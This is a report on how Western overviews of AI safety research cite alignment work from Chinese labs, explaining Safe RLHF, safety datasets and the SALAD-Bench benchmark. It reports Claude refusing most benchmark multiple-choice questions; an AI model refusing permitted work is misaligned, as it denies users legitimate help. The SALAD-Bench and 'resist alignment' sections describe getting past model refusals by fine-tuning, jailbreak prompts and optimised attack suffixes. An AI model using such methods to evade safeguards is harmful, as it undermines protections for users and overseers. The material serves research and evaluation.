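# How Western Overviews of AI Safety Research Cite English-Language Alignment Work from Chinese Labs

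## What is an agenda overview, and which Chinese groups are in question?

Research groups at Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) publish AI safety methods, datasets and tests in English. This report examines the claim that Western papers that introduce or run such tests cite this work, while Western overviews of the field's research agendas leave it out.

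Technical AI safety is the part of computer science that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious unintended harm. Alignment, a large part of it, tries to make AI systems do what people actually want. Most of the work discussed here concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. This report uses seven works as test cases. Four come from Peking University: the training method Safe RLHF, the datasets BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and the paper "Language Models Resist Alignment". Shanghai AI Laboratory produced the other three: the safety test SALAD-Bench, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and the model SafeWork-R1. The report's claim is a hypothesis. A Western overview that discussed one of the seven at length would count against it, as would a series of Western benchmark papers that cited none of them.

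### Three kinds of document

A benchmark paper introduces or runs a standard test for models. SALAD-Bench, for example, checks language models for harmful output across six areas of risk. People who build a test like this need questions from earlier datasets, rival tests for comparison, and perhaps a trained classifier to mark the answers. They cite what they use, so a citation in a benchmark paper is good evidence that they found a work usable, but weaker evidence that they thought it important.

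A literature survey summarises and sorts the methods of a field. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which Jiaming Ji of the Peking University team and colleagues first published in 2023, divides its subject into "forward" alignment (training a system to be aligned) and "backward" alignment (gathering evidence on whether it is, and governing it accordingly). *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a study of Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs), counted 153 Google Scholar citations of the survey within about a year, and noted that a Singaporean government agency cites it in detail in its framework for generative AI. At least one of the group's publications therefore reached English-speaking readers early. But people often cite a survey for its definitions, so these citations are little evidence of how widely the group's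 own methods are known.

An agenda overview maps a field by its lines of research and describes what each one aims at and who pursues it. The most important example here is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, compiled by the research group Arb Research as the third in an annual series. It divides the field into "research agendas", a unit that its *Methodology* acknowledges is loose. An agenda spans several papers and organisations, which may be linked by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Agendas range from the Circuits work at the American company Anthropic, an effort to reverse-engineer neural networks that the review calls very coherent, to "iterative alignment", the repeated adjustment of a model's output, which it calls enormous and leaderless.

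Under this definition, a group can publish widely used papers for years without having an agenda, because someone has to recognise the papers as the work of particular people pursuing a programme. Compilers will recognise this more easily in groups they know.

Some overviews cover Chinese safety work but are not agenda overviews. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, for example, describes SALAD-Bench under its own heading, with a diagram. But it sorts its material by institution and is meant for officials looking for Chinese partners rather than readers who want to know which approaches to alignment exist.

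### Four degrees of notice

An overview can give a work any of four degrees of notice.

| Degree | What the reader finds |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing |
| Cited in support | A reference behind a general statement, for instance that further training can undo a model's safeguards |
| Listed output | The paper's title, as an example of work on some agenda, without discussion |
| Agenda entry | A heading of its own for the line of research, with its aim and its people |

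Absence is the hardest of these to interpret. The Shallow Review cautions that leaving out a paper or a researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance". Any list drawn up by hand will miss things, so one missing paper means little. Omissions would mean more if several papers from the same three institutions were missing across several overviews.

An agenda entry in the 2025 review gives much more detail than a listed output. The heading "Various Redteams", which covers attempts to make current models misbehave, has 57 outputs, and a paper there gets little more than its title and a link. By contrast, the entry *Pragmatic interpretability* on the review's website opens with a sentence on its aim, which is to apply light tools for inspecting a model's internals to concrete safety problems. It then gives a "theory of change", an account of how success would make AI safer,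 followed by the general approach and ten names, including Neel Nanda and Been Kim.

The compilers want to help new researchers orient themselves, learn their options and the existing critiques, and find out whom to ask for more information. For someone looking for a supervisor or a first project, a description with names under it is much more useful than one title among 57.

Funders are the other audience. Manifund's *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, an appeal for money to produce that year's edition, lists helping funders "see quickly what has already been funded" among the review's original goals. It also calls the first edition a standard introductory resource at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. That claim may be somewhat overstated, since people asking for a grant have good reason to play up their readership. The 2025 edition no longer collates public funding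 figures, which makes it less useful to funders than earlier editions. It still gives them a list of work they could fund, which leaves out any line of research without an entry.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Much of the Peking University work starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer when comparing them. RLHF falls at the "iterative alignment" end of the Shallow Review's scale.

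The procedure begins with a prompt and two answers to it. A person marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of such verdicts and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The higher the number, the better people should like the answer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set out the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two such scores into a prediction of which answer a person will prefer:

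$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Here R(A) and R(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time; a two-point lead raises this to about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these predictions fit the recorded verdicts as closely as possible.

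In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The technique is affordable because no person needs to read each new answer. This is also a weakness, because the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model is a stand-in for human judgement that can be wrong.

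Using a single number as the reward creates another problem. People want answers that are both helpful and harmless, but these goals can conflict. For example, a model that refuses every awkward question does no harm but is useless. An annotator who has to pick a single best answer must weigh one goal against the other, and the reward model then learns a mixture of the two. Safe RLHF, from the Peking team, instead trains separate models for helpfulness and harm.

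### The three groups

PKU-Alignment is a research team at Peking University that describes its subject on GitHub as alignment techniques for language models. Its central figure is Yaodong Yang, an assistant professor at the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to SCAI's short biography *Yaodong Yang* (2023), he also leads the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab. He worked on reinforcement learning and game theory before alignment. His staff profile, Peking University's *Yaodong Yang*, lists a master's degree from Imperial College London, a doctorate from University College London and an assistant professorship at King's College London. He is also executive director of the university's Center for AI Safety and Governance, under its director, Ping Zhang. Peking University's *Centers for AI+Humanities and Social Sciences* describes the centre's mission as spanning computer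 science, law and ethics. The mission includes both managing the risks of cutting-edge AI and "safeguarding the healthy growth of China's AI sector". Another Peking University page lists state support awarded to Yang personally, through a scheme for returning overseas scholars and two national programmes for young scientists.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is much larger and is funded by the Shanghai municipal government. Its main purpose is to support China's AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, it may also receive national funding, though only unofficial sources count it among the national laboratories. Tang Xiao'ou, founder of the computer-vision company SenseTime, directed the laboratory until his death in late 2023. Zhou Bowen, who had spent over a decade at IBM and later led AI at the online retailer JD.com, had taken over by mid-2024.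 Safety is not the laboratory's stated focus, but some of its staff work on little else, and research scientist Chao Yang leads a group on the safety of large models. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, whose author often criticises Zhou's ideas, still ranks the laboratory among the most active organisations in Chinese safety research and credits it with much of the country's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

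BAAI is a non-profit research institute founded in 2018 and funded by the Beijing municipal government and the central government's Ministry of Science and Technology. Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026), an announcement of BAAI's annual conference, names Huang Tiejun as chairman of the board and Wang Zhongyuan as president. The institute develops large models and runs an evaluation platform, FlagEval, whose "safety and values" section mixes tests that a British or American institute would recognise, such as help with cyberattacks, with tests for slander of the Chinese Communist Party. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* judges that BAAI's most significant contribution to AI safety is probably international cooperation, through conference sessions with speakers such as Stuart Russell and through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists.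 The essay on Chinese scientists says more bluntly that BAAI "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research". If that is right, an overview may include few BAAI papers because there were few to include. BAAI leads none of the seven test cases.

The three groups are connected. Huang, BAAI's chairman, is also a professor at Peking University. The Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a biography from his 2024–2025 fellowship there, lists Yang's second post as BAAI's chief scientist for LLM safety. Peking University is also a partner in the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Shanghai AI Laboratory is less closely connected, but it and BAAI both belong to official bodies,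 including the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that both had done substantial work on safety evaluation before the association launched in February 2025, but that the quality of its members' evaluations is sometimes unclear.

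### Counting rules

Because these affiliations are so complicated, a count of who cites whom depends on how one classifies each paper. This report counts a paper as Chinese-affiliated when its title page lists an institution in mainland China for at least one author. It does not infer affiliation from names, since many researchers with Chinese names work in California or London. Yang himself once worked in London.

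The affiliations on a paper's title page also determine which of the three groups it belongs to. *Safe RLHF* lists eight authors and one institution, Peking University, so it counts as a Peking University paper and not a BAAI one, regardless of any other posts Yang has held. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2021 paper on how very capable systems might escape human control, does not count as a BAAI paper because Huang, one of its authors, did not list BAAI as an affiliation. An index entry can't replace the title page because it can omit affiliations. For example, the *Yaodong Yang* author page in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics, lists thirteen names for PKU-SafeRLHF but no affiliations.

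This report marks a paper "joint" if its title page lists one of the three groups alongside another institution. BeHonest, a test of honesty in language models, is marked this way because one author lists Shanghai AI Laboratory as an affiliation, but the laboratory does not appear to have led the work. Treating it as simply a Shanghai paper would overstate the laboratory's record, while omitting it would hide a real contribution. A joint paper with American or European co-authors is also a weaker counterexample when a Western overview lists it. The overview's compilers may have noticed the paper because of those co-authors, so its inclusion is weaker evidence of how they treat work from China alone.

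These rules understate BAAI's contribution because its researchers often publish under a university affiliation. Without the "joint" mark, they would also overstate the contribution of any institution with only one author on a large project.

An overview counts as Western if its authors work mainly at North American, European or Australian institutions, regardless of its subject or where it was published.

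## What has the Peking University alignment team contributed?

The Peking University team's alignment papers build on one another. Safe RLHF needs separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm, which BeaverTails and later PKU-SafeRLHF supply. "Language Models Resist Alignment" uses BeaverTails to train models towards safety and then away from it, and scores the results with the harm model from Safe RLHF. Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang co-wrote all four papers. Compilers of an overview who look for a common method and recognisable researchers could reasonably call this work a research agenda.

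### How Safe RLHF works

In ordinary RLHF, annotators give one verdict on each pair of answers, but in Safe RLHF they work in two stages. They first check each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to child abuse, and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then rank two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

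Dai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is a refusal that mentions the legal risks, and the other complies in full. The refusal ranks higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness.

The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, R. Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For one comparison, the loss is

$$\text{loss}_R = -\log \sigma\big(R(\text{better}) - R(\text{worse})\big) $$

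where σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the reward model already scores the better answer three points above the worse one, the loss is about 0.05. If it has them the wrong way round by three points, the loss is about 3.05, and training corrects the model much more strongly.

The harm rankings train a second network, the cost model C, which should give more harmful answers higher scores. Rankings show which of two answers is worse but not whether either is acceptable, so the cost model also learns from the safe/unsafe labels. The formula includes these labels as a sign, s, which is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one.

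$$\text{loss}_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

Here y₁ is the more harmful answer and y₂ the less harmful. The first term is the same kind of comparison as before. The two sign terms push the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it. For example, a harmful answer with a cost of −2 adds about 2.13 to the loss, but only about 0.13 if its cost is +2. Dai and colleagues interpret the sign terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer that has a cost of zero and lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Zero then has a fixed meaning, so developers can use it as a limit.

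Ideally, every answer the language model could write would stay under that limit. Dai and colleagues considered this too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they put the limit on the average instead:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

𝔼 is the average over prompts and the model's answers, and d is a safety margin that the developers choose. They set d to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the later rounds, when the average cost had to fall to −3 or below.

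To solve this problem, the team used a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device in mathematics for turning a limit into a penalty. The language model tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big)$$

where the multiplier λ sets how much harm counts against helpfulness. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the language model and adjusting λ, according to the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, \lambda_{\text{old}}\, \big(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\big)$$

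in which α controls the size of each step. When recent answers are too harmful on average, the bracket is positive and λ rises. When they are safer than the limit requires, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again.

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks how to get into a locked car. Answer A explains in detail how to defeat the lock and has a reward of 4 and a cost of 2. Answer B suggests calling a locksmith and has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The margin d is the same for both answers, so it does not affect the comparison.

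| λ | Answer A: 4 − 2λ | Answer B: 1 + λ | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | A |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | B |

Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and the average cost is 1.5 above the limit. With α at 0.04, its value in the later rounds, one update raises λ by about 3 per cent, to 0.515. If the average cost stayed that high, λ would pass 1 after about 18 updates, and training would begin to favour the locksmith.

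### What the experiment found

Dai and colleagues tested the method on their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters trained on 52,000 examples to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. A local data-labelling firm recruited the annotators. About 200 people applied, and 70 passed a test by matching at least 90 per cent of the researchers' labels.

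The team ran the whole procedure three times. In each round, the latest model wrote new answers, the annotators labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before training the language model again. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also tried to provoke the model into harmful answers (red-teaming) and added the prompts that worked to the training set. This exposed some odd failures, such as the first-round model refusing to name an ideal murder weapon and then comparing knives with guns.

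On the team's evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08 per cent for Alpaca-7B to 2.45 per cent after the third round of training. Human judges also raised the model's Elo rating by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, a 364-point lead means that people prefer the new model's answer about nine times out of ten. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

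The drop from 53 per cent is impressive, but Alpaca-7B started from a low level of safety. In the team's own tests for BeaverTails, it was clearly less safe than Vicuna-7B, another open model of the same size. The team's annotators also judged the final answers, using the same harm categories that had guided the training. The result therefore shows that the model learned the team's standard of harm very well, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would do under a different standard.

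When annotators ranked helpfulness and harm separately, they agreed with one another 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on harm, compared with 61.65 per cent when they gave a single overall verdict. A model trained on the single verdicts became more helpful but improved much less in harmlessness. The team also replaced the adjustable λ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. These comparisons cover one small model and rely on GPT-4 as the judge, but they support the method's two main ideas, which are to separate helpfulness from harm and to adjust the weight between them.

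Dai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They had no access to the text on which Meta originally trained the underlying model, LLaMA. Developers normally mix some of this text back in during RLHF, so the team substituted the Alpaca examples. They also lacked a large collection of high-quality example answers. The method covers single questions and answers and would need reworking for longer conversations. The labelling was expensive, and the base model was already out of date when the paper appeared.

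Using an average creates a problem that better data would not solve. If nine answers each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of +8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful. A larger margin d makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Later papers have tried to tighten the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds directly on Safe RLHF but criticizes it for offering no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. This matters in high-stakes uses, where staying within the limit during training may not be enough. Its method, HC-RLHF, adds a statistical guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two further successors: RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead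 of the average, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with simpler supervised training. Its own method, LARA, balances reward against cost while the model is writing, without changing the model's parameters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) starts from the same constrained problem but uses a fixed penalty, as its subtitle indicates.

HC-RLHF and LARA both keep the split between a reward and a cost. They differ from the Peking team's Safe RLHF mostly in how they enforce the limit. By 2026, Safe RLHF had become a starting point for other researchers' methods.

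### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

The labelled answers may be as useful to other researchers as the method. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs, but only 99,734 of these are distinct, because an average of 3.34 people labelled each one. Alpaca-7B wrote the answers in response to 16,851 prompts, many of which came from a collection of hostile questions that Anthropic had published.

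BeaverTails is unusual in having annotators judge the question and answer as a unit. Older filters score each message for toxicity, so they tend to block an alarming question before the model can respond. In BeaverTails, a question about shoplifting counts as safe if the answer explains why not to do it. A classifier trained on these labels can let the question through and check whether the answer is harmful.

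The labels are noisy. Annotators agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.68 per cent of the time, but agreed on which answer was more helpful only 62.39 per cent of the time, and on which was less harmful only 60.91 per cent. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. The paper's authors point to other weaknesses as well:

- The annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of values in the data.
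- Some categories overlap. Hate speech and discrimination, for example, have a correlation of 0.41.
- Child abuse and animal abuse are rare in the data compared with violence.

The team also found that the number of categories an answer falls into is a poor guide to how bad it is, since an answer in one category can be worse than an answer in several.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the second dataset, addresses some of these problems by adding more categories and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and needs a response from the authorities or professionals. Severe harm affects whole groups for a long time and requires national or international resources. The team drew partly on film ratings, American emergency-management guidance and Anthropic's policy on risks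 from its own models.

| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Question-answer pairs | 99,734 distinct | 265,000 |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | None | 3 |
| Preference comparisons | 361,903 | 166,800 |
| Labelling | Over 70 people | 28 people, working with AI |

One of the nine authors on the 2024 title page gives the company Infinigence-AI as an affiliation, so PKU-SafeRLHF counts as a joint paper.

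While preparing PKU-SafeRLHF, the team noticed that some BeaverTails answers were garbled. To get varied answers, they had turned up the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, and too much randomness produces nonsense. For the new dataset, they generated ten extra answers to each prompt, filtered out the garbled ones and kept those that differed most from each other. Ji and colleagues report that PKU-SafeRLHF still contains garbled or unclear text, but 32 per cent less than BeaverTails.

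Language models wrote over three quarters of the new dataset's prompts, so these may not resemble what real users ask. Some of the 19 harm categories still overlap, and "economic crime" and "white-collar crime" have a correlation of 0.55. Annotators also disagreed about which category some pairs belonged in. The paper concedes that the list may miss some types of harm.

To test the labels' usefulness, the team trained a safety classifier on them and compared it with existing tools. It judged 93 per cent of pairs correctly, against 88 per cent for Meta's Llama Guard 2 and 53 per cent for OpenAI's moderation tool. The comparison probably favours the new classifier, because it was the only one trained on the team's definition of harm. OpenAI's tool flagged just 5 per cent of the unsafe pairs, which suggests that it was built to detect something else. The new classifier was less accurate at grading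 severity, putting only 64 per cent of the most severe pairs and 47 per cent of the minor ones in the right grade.

PKU-SafeRLHF also provides a second test of Safe RLHF's central idea, because annotators ranked the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and also gave a single overall preference. In the BeaverTails experiments, GPT-4 judged the model trained on separate rankings more harmless than the original Alpaca-7B 83 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a model trained on overall preferences. With the newer data, the gains in harmlessness from separate rankings were much smaller, from 86.1 to 86.5 per cent on one model, 88.6 to 94.0 on another and 86.8 to 92.5 on the third. The experiments differ in other ways, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but some of the early advantage may have come from the poor quality of the overall preferences, which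 improved as the labelling did.

Both datasets are free for non-commercial use, so they are convenient for academic tests and classifiers. They also contain many harmful answers, and their creators warn that someone could use them to train a malicious assistant. The team's next experiment did something similar under controlled conditions.

### Why safety training comes undone

A language model acquires most of its knowledge and habits in pre-training on a vast amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller dataset to teach it to behave well. Other researchers had already shown that a little further fine-tuning can undo this good behaviour, sometimes even when the new data is harmless. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that this happens because models are "elastic", meaning that after fine-tuning they tend to return towards the behaviour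 they acquired in pre-training.

The theoretical part of the paper treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so the compression rate shows how closely the model fits a dataset. The authors consider a large dataset D₁, which represents pre-training, a small one, D₂, which represents alignment, and a still smaller disturbance, D₃. Their main theorem concerns what happens as the disturbance grows:

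$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \cdot \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The quantities γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, vertical bars give the size of a dataset, and Θ means that the relation holds up to a constant factor. If the pre-training data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, a small disturbance damages the model's fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times faster than its fit to the pre-training data. The paper compares this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the soft spring stretches a lot and the stiff one hardly moves. The pre-training data acts as the stiff spring because there is so much of it.

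The proof depends on an assumption about how probability is spread across the possible texts in each dataset, and the paper lists this assumption as the theory's main limitation. The proof also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers use them one after another. Much of the argument therefore depends on the experiments.

In one experiment, the researchers tested whether models resist alignment. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model and saved an early, a middle and a late copy. They then trained earlier copies to imitate the answers of later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. If models resist alignment, training a later copy to imitate an earlier one should be easier and produce a lower training loss. The loss was lower in that direction in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. For Llama2-7B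 on the Alpaca data, it was 0.167 when a later copy imitated an earlier one and 0.235 in the other direction.

The pattern is consistent, but in six of the nine comparisons on safety data the gap was less than 0.01, and the paper's table gives no margins of error. Training loss also depends on how predictable the imitated text is. If the early copies produced more predictable answers, imitating them would be easier for reasons unrelated to elasticity.

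The experiment on "rebound" is more persuasive. The team fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Google's Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples from BeaverTails, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than the others'. After the initial fall, the scores levelled off, which fits the idea that the models had returned close to their pre-training behaviour. A parallel test with positive and negative film reviews gave a similar result. The higher starting scores might explain the steeper drop, but not why the models with the most safe training finished lowest.

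Rebound was also stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes from three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, the largest with seven billion parameters, and from three stages in the pre-training of one small model, TinyLlama. Ji and colleagues leave the exact relationship with size to future work, and they did not follow a model through all of pre-training and alignment because of the cost.

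If the claim is right, outsiders could cheaply remove the safeguards from models whose parameters have been released. The gains from Safe RLHF, the team's own earlier method, could be equally fragile, since it is also a form of fine-tuning. The resistance experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so it does not show whether the effects of reinforcement learning last any longer. The team calls for more robust alignment methods and suggests removing harmful text before pre-training, though it considers this expensive.

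### The survey and the move to images

The team's survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), of which a journal version followed in 2025, looks well beyond language-model training and aims to cover almost all of the field's major research agendas. It sets out four objectives under the acronym RICE:

- Robustness: the system behaves well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions.
- Interpretability: people can understand how it reaches its results.
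- Controllability: people can direct and correct it.
- Ethicality: it respects human values and norms.

The survey then divides each half of its forward/backward scheme in two. Forward alignment consists of learning from feedback, which includes RLHF, and learning under distribution shift (making sure that good behaviour survives when conditions differ from those in training). Backward alignment consists of assurance (checking that a system is aligned) and governance. Safe RLHF belongs under learning from feedback. "Language Models Resist Alignment" is harder to place because it studies a training method to show how it fails.

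Other authors have adopted the forward/backward distinction, though not always with the same meaning. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) stays close to the original meaning and uses the distinction to limit its scope to forward methods. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) credits the survey but redefines backward alignment as changing a trained model's parameters during or after deployment. That definition would exclude safety tests that leave the model unchanged, although testing is central to backward alignment in the survey.

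The team has also continued to develop its training methods. The PKU-SafeRLHF paper mentions Aligner (2024), a less resource-intensive method that uses "weak-to-strong correction", in which a weaker model corrects a stronger model's answers. This is closely related to a long-standing concern in alignment research about how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. Labels for text alone are not enough for these models because a picture can change what a question means. "How do I use this?" is harmless next to a photograph of a kettle but may not be next to one of a weapon. The team built a new dataset by collecting images and generating questions about them, then answers, with separate annotations for helpfulness and safety and a grading of harm. The training procedure is almost the same as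 in 2023. It uses the same rule to update λ and estimates harm from a moving average of the cost model's scores, so many safe answers can still offset a few very harmful ones.

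## What have Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI contributed?

Shanghai AI Laboratory has contributed much more than BAAI. Its safety work covers more topics than the Peking University team's, but its papers are less similar in method. Between 2024 and 2026 the laboratory published a large benchmark, a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, two rounds of tests based on that framework, and a model trained for safety. Some researchers worked on several of these. Jing Shao, for example, is a corresponding author of SALAD-Bench, the second round of tests, and a paper on collusion among AI agents.

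### SALAD-Bench

*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) identified several weaknesses in earlier safety tests. Most covered only a narrow kind of harm, such as toxic language. Some had become too easy, with modern models answering safely about 99 per cent of the time. Human marking was slow, and marking by GPT was expensive. Seven of the eight authors list Shanghai AI Laboratory as an affiliation. The other institutions listed are universities in mainland China and Hong Kong, so the paper counts as joint but has no Western co-author.

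The benchmark sorts harm into six domains, which split into 16 tasks and then 66 categories.

| Domain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | Toxic content, unfair representation, adult content |
| Misinformation | False beliefs and misconceptions |
| Information and safety | Exposure of private data, dangerous information |
| Malicious use | Influence operations, security threats, crime, fraud, defamation |
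| Human autonomy and integrity | Violation of personal property, manipulation |
| Socioeconomic | Risky finance, questionable trade, labour issues |

Each category has at least 200 questions, so a good overall score can't hide a weakness in, say, financial advice.

The base set contains about 21,000 questions. Many come from existing collections, including the hostile questions from Anthropic that BeaverTails also used. The team generated the rest with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which would normally refuse to write harmful questions but complied after fine-tuning on about 500 harmful question-answer pairs. "Language Models Resist Alignment" tries to explain this kind of fragility. The team then removed duplicates and used a scoring model from the Safe RLHF project to filter out harmless questions. Three language models assigned each remaining question to a category by unanimous vote. On a random sample,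 their labels matched those of human annotators 94.3 per cent of the time.

Modern models easily refuse many of these questions, so Li and colleagues built a harder, "attack-enhanced" subset. They put every base question to a range of models, discarded the questions that most models refused, and kept about 4,000. They then applied known attacks to each question, such as adding human-written prompts designed to get a model to break its rules (jailbreaks), having a second language model rewrite the question, or adding a string of text that an algorithm had optimised to make refusal less likely. This produced about 240,000 candidates, and the team kept the 5,000 that drew the most unsafe answers.

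The "defence-enhanced" subset tests attack methods instead of models. The team took about 2,000 of the questions that models refused most often, applied attacks to them, and kept the 200 on which the attacks succeeded least often. To each of these they added the defensive prompt that protected it best. The last part of the benchmark is a set of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions in which a model must pick out either the safe or the unsafe answers from a list.

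A safety classifier called MD-Judge marks the free-text answers. Li and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a small open model, partly on BeaverTails and partly on disguised questions with labels from GPT-4. They compare classifiers by F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of unsafe answers a classifier catches with the share of the answers it flags that are actually unsafe. On disguised questions, MD-Judge scored 0.873, GPT-4 0.827 and Meta's Llama Guard only 0.085. This comparison favours MD-Judge because it had trained on similar material.

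Two tests from other teams are fairer. On HarmBench, MD-Judge was right 83.72 per cent of the time and GPT-4 84.46 per cent. On LifeTox, MD-Judge scored 79.27 per cent and GPT-4 77.43 per cent. MD-Judge beat Llama Guard by about 20 points on both tests. A small, free classifier that roughly matches GPT-4 gives researchers with thousands of answers to mark a practical reason to use the benchmark.

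The main results are the percentages of safe answers on the base and attack-enhanced questions:

| Model | Base | Attack-enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 99.77 | 88.02 |
| GPT-4 | 93.49 | 80.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.62 | 73.38 |
| Gemini Pro | 88.32 | 19.98 |
| Llama-2-13B | 96.81 | 65.72 |
| Qwen-72B | 94.40 | 6.94 |
| Vicuna-7B | 44.46 | 4.20 |

Qwen-72B and GPT-4 look equally safe on plain questions, but only GPT-4 still looks safe under attack. Qwen-72B's score drops steeply partly because the team chose the 5,000 questions on which models did worst. It would presumably resist more than 7 per cent of attacks in ordinary use, so the differences between models are more informative than the percentages. The models are also long out of date.

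Jailbreaks written by people were the most effective attacks. Against Llama-2-7B, at least one of them succeeded on 89.5 per cent of the defence-enhanced questions, although a single jailbreak succeeded only 11 per cent of the time on average. One defence, using GPT to paraphrase disguised questions before they reached the model, cut the success rate of attacks on Mistral-7B from 93.60 to 24.98 per cent. Random changes to the text did little and sometimes helped the attacks. Random swaps, for example, raised the success rate against Llama-2-13B from 34.28 to 54.94 per cent.

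Caution lowered Claude's score on the multiple-choice questions. It refused 61.87 per cent of them and got only 22.23 per cent right, whereas GPT-4 refused none and got 88.96 per cent right. Some low scores had nothing to do with safety. InternLM-20B refused no questions and scored 3.85 per cent, which Li and colleagues attribute to its weak ability to follow instructions.

SALAD-Bench acknowledges that its categories may become outdated and that its results depend on the accuracy of MD-Judge. It also relied more on automatic filters than on human checking, so errors in the Safe RLHF scoring model could have affected which questions were kept.

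### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

Question-and-answer tests are poorly suited to assessing some dangers, such as a model copying itself to another server. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, published a framework they co-wrote for managing such risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the framework's release coincided with that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, and describes the accompanying tests as building on global best practices.

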